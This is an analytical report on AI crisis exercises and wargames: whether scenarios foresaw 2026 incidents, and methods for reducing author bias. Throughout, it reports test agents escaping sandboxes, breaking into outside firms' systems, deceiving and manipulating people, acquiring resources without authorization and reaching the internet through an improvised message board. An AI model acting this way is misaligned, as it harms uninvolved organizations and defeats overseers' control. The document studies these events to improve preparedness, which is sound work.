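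| Agents ignored users' orders | October 2025–March 2026 | Ottawa workshop, 2025 | Yes | No | Partly anticipated |

The Ottawa workshop gets full marks for misuse because Cass-Beggs and da Mota list cyberattacks by rogue actors using AI among the main risks. It gets only half marks for disobedient agents because, although one of its scenarios was about AI that nobody could control, that AI was a superintelligence and the real agents were mostly office software.

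Robot Insurgency deserves more credit than "partly" suggests. Its players argued about who was behind an attack by AI agents and asked for faster ways to find out. A real company was in roughly the same position as RAND's imaginary officials for at least four days. Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion on July 16, 2026, and OpenAI didn't connect it to its own models until July 20.

Nearly all the missing rows concern mundane failures. RAND builds each of its "Day After" scenarios around an acute crisis for American national or economic security, which excludes incidents like a bad answer on a company forum. That rule is sensible for people who advise presidents, but most organizers of published exercises have had similar audiences, so few people have written scenarios about the failures an ordinary firm is most likely to meet.

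### Had anyone imagined the test as the source?

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) came closest to anticipating what the agents did, and later claimed some credit. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), published two days after AISI's report, IST recalled that its 2025 exercises used a loss-of-control scenario at a leading AI company and showed that monitoring lagged behind what models could do. The warning about monitoring was right, since nobody was watching any of these tests closely enough to stop the agents in time.

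The other similarities are weaker. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), players in the April exercise received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control, then signs of foreign interference and of a possible Chinese discovery of AGI. They played bodies such as the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government. The published summary doesn't mention a safety test, an evaluator role, or a role for an outside company whose systems an agent had entered.

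IST's later work also treated tests as contained. In February 2026, *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposed seven warning signs, including deception, manipulation and unauthorized acquisition of resources. Although it was a framework and not an exercise, it described what AISI's agent would do in July better than any of the exercises had. Its scale, which ran from 0 to 5, put warning signs that appear only in research or controlled tests at Level 1 and isolated incidents in real use at Level 2. The scale had no obvious place for a test that damages real systems.

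Rating the severity of an incident takes judgment even after it has happened. IST put the summer's incidents at Level 2, but a reader could use the same scale to place them higher. Level 3 is for several production incidents with a consistent pattern. One sign of Level 4 is three or more indicators in a single case, and IST found that many in AISI's case.

In most other exercises, safety tests were either missing or served as a safeguard. In one run of the AI Futures Project's game, the companies' tests didn't detect that an AI was seeking power, but the tests did no damage. RAND didn't specify where the agents in Robot Insurgency came from, so they could have escaped from a test, but the published account doesn't suggest that anyone raised this possibility. Officials in RAND's European exercises, which AISI had helped to develop, wanted more independent testing of AI. Like the Army Corps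 of Engineers before Hurricane Pam, an institute that tests models is unlikely to propose a scenario in which its own work fails. More testing may still be a good idea, but players who had faced an AI escaping from a test would probably have added some conditions.

Experts asked to review such a scenario might well have rejected it. AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough. By April 2026, though, a scenario writer could have cited a published precedent. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic told a model called Claude Mythos Preview to try to escape from a restricted environment, and that the model escaped, then went further and posted details of its escape online. The first of the four Claude break-ins had already happened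 by then, but Anthropic didn't find it until August.

An exercise on this theme could have been useful even without predicting the details. In late May, one OpenAI team noticed agents using the improvised message board and getting onto the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't grasp what that meant, and the tests resumed. A tabletop exercise that began with "a test agent has reached the internet" would have given both groups a reason to find out whom to tell.

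### What a looser match would change

Under the strict rule, the exercises anticipated one of seven types of event (14 percent). If partial matches count, they anticipated three (43 percent).

The total depends heavily on the rule about dates. Canary Trap's undated scenarios include an agent that shows users data they shouldn't see, and an AI workflow that goes wrong without an attacker. In one run of the AI Futures Project's exercise, also undated, AIs gained power by persuading people. If all of these came before the events, three of the absent rows become partial matches and the total rises to six of seven, with only cheating unmatched. A judge who accepted any earlier scenario in which AI does damage would count all seven. A very strict judge might count none, because Cass-Beggs and da Mota mention cyberattacks by rogue actors in a single line and don't describe how one would unfold.

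The choice of rows matters just as much. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven areas of misuse, including fraud, surveillance and influence operations. If each area had its own row and exercises had anticipated all seven, the strict score would rise from 14 percent to 54 percent (7 of 13), even though authors had not imagined agents' mistakes any better.

So the percentages mainly show how much a claim to have foreseen an incident in an exercise depends on who matches the incidents to the scenarios. The finding that none of the scenarios examined had a safety test as the cause is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on the percentages. A single earlier scenario with that cause could overturn it, and there may be one among the hundreds of RAND runs or in an AI company's files.

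The number of risks an exercise correctly predicted is also a poor measure of it when used alone. An author who listed every conceivable disaster would include every risk that later occurred, but the list would not help anyone decide what to prepare for.

### Disasters that haven't happened

An imagined disaster that never happened isn't necessarily a false alarm. RAND ran Robot Insurgency in spring 2025 and sets its scenarios 12 to 18 months ahead, so the imagined attack on Los Angeles would have happened by now.

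RAND never offered the scenario as a forecast, and two years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about the risk of such a rare event. If a catastrophe has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, the chance of getting through two years without one is 0.98², or about 96 percent. At 20 percent a year, the chance is still 64 percent. Two quiet years are only 1.5 times as likely under the lower estimate (0.96 ÷ 0.64), so they should shift opinion only slightly toward it. They are stronger evidence against a 2024 prediction that a catastrophe was nearly certain by 2026.

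Smaller events can change the estimate more than the absence of large ones. The summer's break-ins show that agents can attack outside systems without being ordered to, which is one step in Robot Insurgency. They provide no evidence for some other steps, such as agents taking over factories. Anthropic found that its models never deviated from trying to solve their assigned exercise. OpenAI's agents were mostly trying to pass a test, although some drifted into helping the group.

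The share of known events that exercises anticipated is an incomplete measure of their coverage, because it leaves out events that haven't happened yet and those that nobody has made public.

### Incident records have authors too

The organizations that Anthropic managed to reach in July hadn't noticed that Claude had been in their systems. Anthropic went looking because OpenAI had published first, and there would be no record if it hadn't. Its first search missed the January case. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

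Other companies said less. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called Meta's disclosure very brief and vague. The three break-ins by Google's models became public on September 18, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported them. According to the headline of TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), Google kept them quiet for months. Irregular says it told the developers in late July, so if that was how Google found out, Google kept quiet for about seven weeks. An author who wrote a scenario in August would have believed that Google's models had no such incidents.

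Anthropic published the most detail about its models' behavior and so has the longest list of embarrassing facts. Ranking companies by the number of known incidents will penalize Anthropic for investigating its models and discourage companies from doing so.

Public databases of such events inherit these gaps and add their own. The OECD's AI incident monitor has at least two entries for Meta's break-in, both with AI-generated summaries. According to OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), no damage occurred. In OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), the same event counts as harm to property and disruption of operations. Someone adding up entries would count it twice and could report that half of such break-ins cause harm.

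The AI Incident Database, another public catalogue, has a single entry for all 19 actions in AISI's test. Grouping them is reasonable, but it means that one "incident" there can be anything from a single bad answer to several days of deception by several agents. The entry also dates the start to July 26, a day later than AISI does. This error hardly matters, but few people who use a database will check it against the original report.

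Incident databases are weakest on causes, which scenario authors most need to know. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that these databases usually lack sensitive information, such as the agent's reasoning, because reporting is voluntary. Anthropic had that information and still changed its diagnosis, so a volunteer working from a news story has little chance of telling whether an incident was caused by a misconfigured test or by reckless behavior by the model.

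Evidence on misuse is even more limited. The Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026) argues that the main gap is in knowing what attackers achieve with AI, since developers and governments have concentrated on measuring what models can do in controlled tests. There is no agreed standard for labelling a cyber incident as AI-related. AI developers see what people ask their models to do but seldom learn whether an attack succeeded. Firms that monitor networks or individual computers see the attack but usually can't tell whether AI helped.

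The Forum still quotes a security company's figure of an 89 percent rise in AI-enabled operations by attackers during 2025. There is no agreed standard, so some of that rise may reflect analysts getting better at spotting AI, or quicker to assume it. The Forum also recommends that organizations join the coalition it founded to fill the gap, so it has an interest in describing the gap as large. However, its account of who can see which information is specific enough for specialists to check.

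It also warns that attackers are moving to open-weight models, whose developers can see almost nothing of how they are used once the files are public. If that continues, a growing share of published incidents could involve the closed models of companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, simply because those companies still have logs to search.

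## Designs that depend less on one author

Incident records grow slowly and unevenly, so organizers can't count on them to reveal what an exercise missed. But organizers can design exercises so that one author's blind spots matter less. Some methods are nearly free, while others cost more than the exercise itself. Most of the evidence about these methods comes from software engineering and military wargames, since published AI exercises have used only some of them.

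### Four runs or four authors?

Suppose one author in five would write a premise that allows a certain risk, such as the insurer's agent deleting files under a court order. Suppose also that players with such a premise notice the risk in 60 percent of runs. An organizer who can afford four runs could use one author's scenario four times. The chance of finding the risk is then:

0.2 × (1 − 0.4⁴) ≈ 19 percent

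Alternatively, four authors could each write a scenario without consulting the others, and the organizer could run each scenario once. Each run would have a 12 percent chance of finding the risk (0.2 × 0.6), so the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.88⁴ ≈ 40 percent

Running the single scenario a thousand times couldn't raise the chance of finding the risk above 20 percent, because four in five authors would have written a premise that excludes it.

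Both plans average 0.48 findings of the risk per four runs. With one author, usually no group finds the risk, but if the premise allows it, two or three of the four groups probably will. An organizer who counts runs will be impressed by those two or three findings, although they mostly reflect one author's choice.

The 20 and 60 percent figures are invented, and the result depends on them. The next table also shows what happens if players notice the risk in only 25 percent of runs, and what each plan costs if writing a scenario costs as much as three runs.

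| How the organizer uses four runs | Chance of finding the risk (60% per run) | Chance (25% per run) | Cost, in runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One scenario, four times | 19% | 14% | 7 |
| Two scenarios, twice each | 31% | 17% | 10 |
| Four scenarios, once each | 40% | 19% | 16 |

If a risk is hard to notice, like the compromised phone networks that came up in only one run of Robot Insurgency, repeating the exercise helps more than adding authors.

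The calculation also assumes that the authors choose independently. If all four come from network security, they may all write about an intruder, and the chance falls back to 19 percent. If they think alike half the time and independently the other half, the chance is about 30 percent. Using four authors from one office instead of one author may therefore raise the chance only a little.

### Estimating what nobody listed

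Independent authors also make it possible to estimate how many risks they all missed, using capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. Biologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If many of the second batch have marks, the population is probably small.

Suppose one author lists 20 risks from the insurer's agent, another lists 15, and six are on both lists. The second author found six of the first author's 20 risks, or 30 percent. If the second author's 15 risks are also 30 percent of all the risks there are, the total is 50:

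20 × 15 ÷ 6 = 50

The two lists contain 29 different risks (20 + 15 − 6), so about 21 are on neither.

Software engineers have used the method since 1992, according to Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004) in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Several inspectors read the same document separately, and a manager uses the overlap between the defects they find to help decide whether to order another inspection. In *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) simulated inspections by pairs who differed in skill, with some defects harder to find than others. A version of the formula that corrects for small samples worked best, and led to better decisions than the usual practice of never inspecting again. This version lowers the insurer's estimated total from 50 to 47. Even if every assumption holds, chance alone leaves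 a range from about 29, the number already seen, to the high 60s.

The bigger problem is that the assumptions rarely hold. Two authors who think alike will list more of the same risks. With 12 in common instead of six, the formula gives a total of 25, of which they have already found 23. The insurer would conclude that only two risks are missing, when the authors may have the same blind spots.

This can happen even if the authors have never met, because some risks are easier to think of than others. Suppose there are 100 risks. Ten are so obvious that both authors list them, and each author has a one-in-ten chance of thinking of each of the other 90. Each author will list about 19 risks, and about 11 will be on both lists, so the formula gives a total of about 33 instead of 100.

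*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested the method on inspections of documents in which the number of defects was known. The estimates also tended to be too low, and no version of the formula was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors. The version the paper recommends overall, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others, was typically 27 percent too low with three inspectors.

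In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found underestimates, and they improved the estimates with a correction based on experience. There is no such experience with AI risks, because nobody has a complete list of past risks to compare with the estimates. The number of defects in a document also stays fixed during inspection, whereas a new model or tool can add risks to the insurer's agent overnight.

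An organizer can also push the estimate too high by choosing authors who are very different. A security specialist and an employment lawyer might list only one risk in common, which would give an estimated total of 300. Someone also has to decide whether "the agent deletes evidence" and "the agent tidies the archive" are the same risk, and a few such decisions can change the estimate a lot.

For AI exercises, the estimate is best used as a warning. If four separate authors list few of the same risks, they have probably missed many. The organizer learns little from a large overlap, because the authors may have found nearly everything or may just think alike. The three groups in Valencia came close to producing suitable data, but they weren't independent enough.

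### Changing one thing at a time

Adding authors produces more premises, but it doesn't show how any part of a premise affects the players. An experimental wargame can show this, because the organizers change one element and keep everything else the same. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a large one, the International Crisis Wargame, with 580 players in 115 teams (*Hacking Nuclear Stability*, 2023).

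Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear power in a dispute with an equally strong neighbor. The researchers randomly assigned teams to four conditions, which varied whether the team could hack the neighbor's nuclear command system (an "exploit") and whether the neighbor could hack the team's (a "vulnerability"). Teams wrote a response to a first crisis and then to a more violent one. They had no live opponent or referee, so every team faced the same events.

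| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

In the game, vulnerability mostly made teams more cautious, although many scholars had expected vulnerable countries to strike first out of fear. Some vulnerable teams reacted by allowing lower commanders or automatic systems to launch the weapons. All the teams that used nuclear weapons had the exploit.

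Even with 580 players, these percentages describe few teams. If the four groups were about equal in size, roughly nine teams used nuclear weapons. If the exploit made no difference, the chance that all nine would have had one is about one in 500, so it probably did matter. But 21 and 11 percent are only about six teams and three, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about half the time. The difference in nuclear alerts could easily be due to chance too.

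Schneider and colleagues conclude that players were overconfident in the exploit. However, the handout told players that the exploit had a high probability of success, so teams that relied on it were partly trusting the authors' claim. The teams without an exploit provide better evidence of overconfidence, since just over 30 percent of them still included one in their plans in the second crisis.

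This is encouraging evidence that players can escape a premise. But those teams had been told on a slide that they had no access to the neighbor's nuclear command system, which may have given them the idea. A control group that had never heard of such an attack would have better tested what players come up with by themselves.

The same design could measure how much telling players the cause of an AI crisis limits what they find. One group of the insurer's managers would hear that an intruder deleted the records, another that the agent did it at an employee's request, and a control group only that the records were gone. The organizers would then count how many teams in each group asked about court orders.

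Such an experiment would be expensive. If 20 percent of teams ask about court orders under one premise and 40 percent under another, organizers would need about 80 teams in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. With five people to a team, that makes 800 people for just two groups. Using AI models as players, as League and Dawson did in their crisis games, would be cheaper, but the results would describe those models better than they describe insurance managers.

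An experiment doesn't necessarily improve coverage either. All 115 teams in the International Crisis Wargame faced the same territorial dispute, so the researchers learned a lot, but only about that crisis.

NATO has tried to make wargames easier to compare. SAS-139, its research group on analytical wargaming, recommended a standard reference, and NATO's wargaming handbook is meant to be one for terms and procedures. Britain's defence ministry has a framework for wargames meant to produce data for later analysis. According to *The Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub and the Analysis-Led Wargaming Framework*, a UK government publication, the framework began as part of a bid by BAE Systems, an arms manufacturer, and drew on a review of known flaws in wargaming. The company's commercial interest is a reason to check the framework, but its rules about data may still be sensible. Common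 standards make it easier to compare games by different authors, but they don't make the authors' ideas more varied.

### Building a set of scenarios

Organizers can get more varied premises without recruiting more authors by listing the main uncertainties and combining them, as the Ottawa workshop did with its 30 combinations. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, used a larger version of this method for a set of scenarios about advanced AI and published most of its reasoning.

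The staff began with 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI. They kept nine that seemed fairly independent, such as whether AI agents can do economically useful work, whether anyone has a reliable way to align very capable systems, and whether countries have signed a safety agreement. Answering yes or no for each factor gives 2⁹ = 512 possible worlds. The staff discarded those they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories.

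Publishing the scenarios an exercise rules out lets readers challenge those decisions. For example, the Centre for Future Generations assumed that one developer can't be a year ahead of everyone else while America's lead over China is under a year, unless there is an international agreement. But both can be true if the leading developer is Chinese. Readers can spot this because the Centre published its rule. In most exercises, nobody outside the planning team would know that the team had ruled this scenario out.

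The Centre also left out worlds in which people can freely download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. A policymaker who reads the whole set will therefore see powerful open models only in stories where people misuse them, and shouldn't treat that as evidence that such misuse is likely.

A systematic method makes an author consider more combinations of factors, but the author still chooses what to combine. The staff also set aside the combination of unsolved alignment and AI that can't greatly speed up AI research, because they considered misalignment less important in such worlds. This excluded many everyday failures, such as an agent deleting a company's database, that don't require the ability to automate AI research. They dropped job loss too, one of the original 25 factors, because they thought it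 depended mostly on how autonomous AI becomes.

An organizer can't run hundreds of combinations, but could do what software testers often do and choose a few that together include every pair of settings at least once. Six scenarios are enough for nine yes-or-no factors, although the choice would be more complicated if some settings can't occur together. The organizer could then see whether a finding holds when any two factors change.

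There seems to be no direct evidence that scenario sets find more risks than the same number of scenarios by separate authors. Scenario sets also take time to produce. The Centre's project ran from August 2024 to April 2025, and the staff had to keep revising it as new models came out and politics changed.

### Starting from incidents or from the players

An author can also take the premise from a real incident, which limits the freedom to pick a convenient cause. For example, an exercise could begin when one team notices the message board that OpenAI's agents improvised. The organizers would then change one fact, so that the agents have also reached a customer's data, and see whether the players' plan still works. Players would find it harder to dismiss such a premise as implausible, because most of it happened.

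Bisconti and colleagues drew on reported incidents in this way for their office tests of AI agents. Alice, the British coronavirus exercise, was based on a real outbreak. This led its human players to many of the right questions, but the scenario was too small to test their answers. An author who borrows an incident should keep its cause and try a much larger scale.

Incidents are a weaker guide to unprecedented events. RAND's scenario of agents taking over factories could not have come from any public record. An author can reach such an event by changing the facts of a real incident one at a time, but after five or six changes the incident no longer makes the story much more credible. Incident reports also carry the biases and early mistakes of the companies that made them.

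Asking the players to write the premise avoids some of the dependence on one author. Before they see any scenario, each player could spend ten minutes describing how the organization's agent might cause serious harm. The facilitator would draw one story at random for the group to play, and the report would include all the others. The insurer's records manager could then raise court orders without having to dispute the scenario.

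Kieslich and colleagues tried the writing half of this method when they collected 119 stories about AI in the news, but nobody played the stories out. Barnett and Diakopoulos's work suggests that each extra writer adds something, but less than the one before. The method takes perhaps an hour and needs a facilitator who can improvise. Its main weakness is that colleagues often share assumptions, so it works best when outsiders take part, such as a customer or a union representative.

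### Reviewers who can say no

Someone outside the project can also check the author's choices before play begins. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson et al., 2017), which came out of a working group of experienced wargamers on what makes games useful or deceptive, recommends that an independent review board examine a game's objectives, assumptions, scenario, rulings, data and analysis. It says the board should be "empowered", which presumably means the board can do more than comment.

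They also advise putting the sponsor on the red team and keeping it off the blue team and out of adjudication. This is an attractive idea for AI exercises because a vendor playing red would have to use its technical knowledge to show how its own product could fail, and would have no say over whether the defense worked.

Some of the group's other advice works against independence. Its working definition of a valid wargame includes the sponsor accepting it as valid. Its list of features of good games includes having the sponsor approve the adjudication rules and dealing with "unintended negative lessons" so that participants don't leave with them. Preventing such lessons may be sensible if a quirk in the rules has misled the players. But an unwelcome surprise about the sponsor's product is also an unintended negative lesson, and finding such surprises is a good reason to hold an exercise. The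 group based its recommendations on its members' experience and did not test whether review boards improve games.

The Centre for Future Generations has tried a milder form of review for AI scenarios. It asked about 20 outside experts to comment on drafts and excluded people with direct industry ties. The first draft assumed that an AI arms race would lead to open conflict. In response to the comments, the staff added a second ending in which the rivalry continues without war.

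The reviewers had no commercial stake, but many were scenario authors. They included Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, Cass-Beggs and da Mota, who ran the Ottawa workshop, and a researcher from RAND. They know the subject, so it makes sense to consult them, but any resemblance between the Centre's scenarios and *AI 2027* is then weak evidence for either. A review panel for the next set could include a hospital administrator or an insurance lawyer who has never written an AI scenario.

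Even if a scenario is reviewed before play, its author can interpret the results generously afterwards, so the organizer also needs analysts who had no part in writing it. Two of them could read the players' notes separately, list the risks, and compare their lists before seeing the author's. Intelligence Rising had some of this independence, because a colleague who had never facilitated the game led the session that collected the facilitators' views. Analysts who know nothing about the game may misread the notes, so the author should be able to correct facts but not choose the findings.

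Publishing the data lets outsiders check the analysis later. Schneider and colleagues read the teams' plans for the second crisis and counted 43 that discussed attacking the enemy's nuclear forces. Their replication files are online, so skeptics can check their work without recruiting another 580 players.

### What to publish

The easiest safeguard is to publish a page listing who paid for the exercise, who wrote the premise, who analyzed the results, and which scenarios the organizers rejected and why. Some of this disclosure is already common. Harding and Dickson's *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* names the foundation that supported its wargames at the top of the report, and RAND lists its donors. Organizers disclose rejected scenarios much less often, although these would help readers more than a donor's name, because readers could see which other crises the exercise might have covered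 and not only that funding could have influenced the choice.

Publishing an exercise's full materials can further reduce its dependence on one author. The Hoover Institution offers what people need to host the International Crisis Wargame themselves. A new host can check whether the results hold with different players, or rewrite the premise. Hosts who keep the premise unchanged, like the water utilities that use CISA's scenario, will run the exercise more times without adding a new author.

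Secrecy is a fair objection to all this. A government can't publish a realistic plan for attacking its power grid, and a company won't readily list the ways its agent could ruin a customer. Publication can also spoil an exercise for future players, and an AI model may learn the scenario from its training data and recognize it in a test. But most of these problems come from publishing the details. An organizer could publish "rejected: agent error without an attacker; reason: outside our remit" without helping an attacker. The full version could go to an auditor with a set release date, because without one its release may take as long as that of the Millennium Challenge memo.

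### What organizers have tried with AI

The table covers published work only, so governments and companies may have gone further in private.

| Design | Main cost | Used for AI? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several authors given the same brief | Writing each scenario | Proposed |
| Estimate from overlapping lists | Keeping at least four authors apart | Proposed |
| Experiment with a control group | Hundreds of players | A few runs with AI players; proposed for human teams |
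| Scenario set | Months of staff time | Tried in Ottawa and Brussels |
| Scenario from an incident | Getting reliable facts | Tried in tests of AI agents; proposed for exercises with people |
| Scenario written by players | About an hour and a flexible facilitator | People have written stories; playing them is a proposal |
| Independent review | Reviewers' time and the sponsor's control | Tried, with reviewers who could only advise |
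| Separate analysts | A second team | Tried in part |
| Publishing funders and rejected scenarios | Little money, some secrecy | Tried, though rarely for rejected scenarios |

An organizer with a small budget could start with the simplest changes. Naming the funder and the rejected scenarios takes an afternoon, and writing before play takes ten minutes. The next best use of money is probably a second author. On the earlier assumptions, two scenarios by different authors, run once each, would cost as much as eight runs and have a 23 percent chance of finding the risk. One scenario run four times would cost as much as seven runs and have a 19 percent chance. The advantage is small, and it disappears if both authors think alike.

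Variety also has drawbacks besides the added expense. Four unrelated scenarios give players less time with each and make it hard to compare how groups responded. They may also leave a sponsor with four lists of worries and no tested plan. If the insurer wants every night shift to know how to switch off the agent, it should run one good scenario with all of them. It should look for a second author when it wants to know what else the agent might do.
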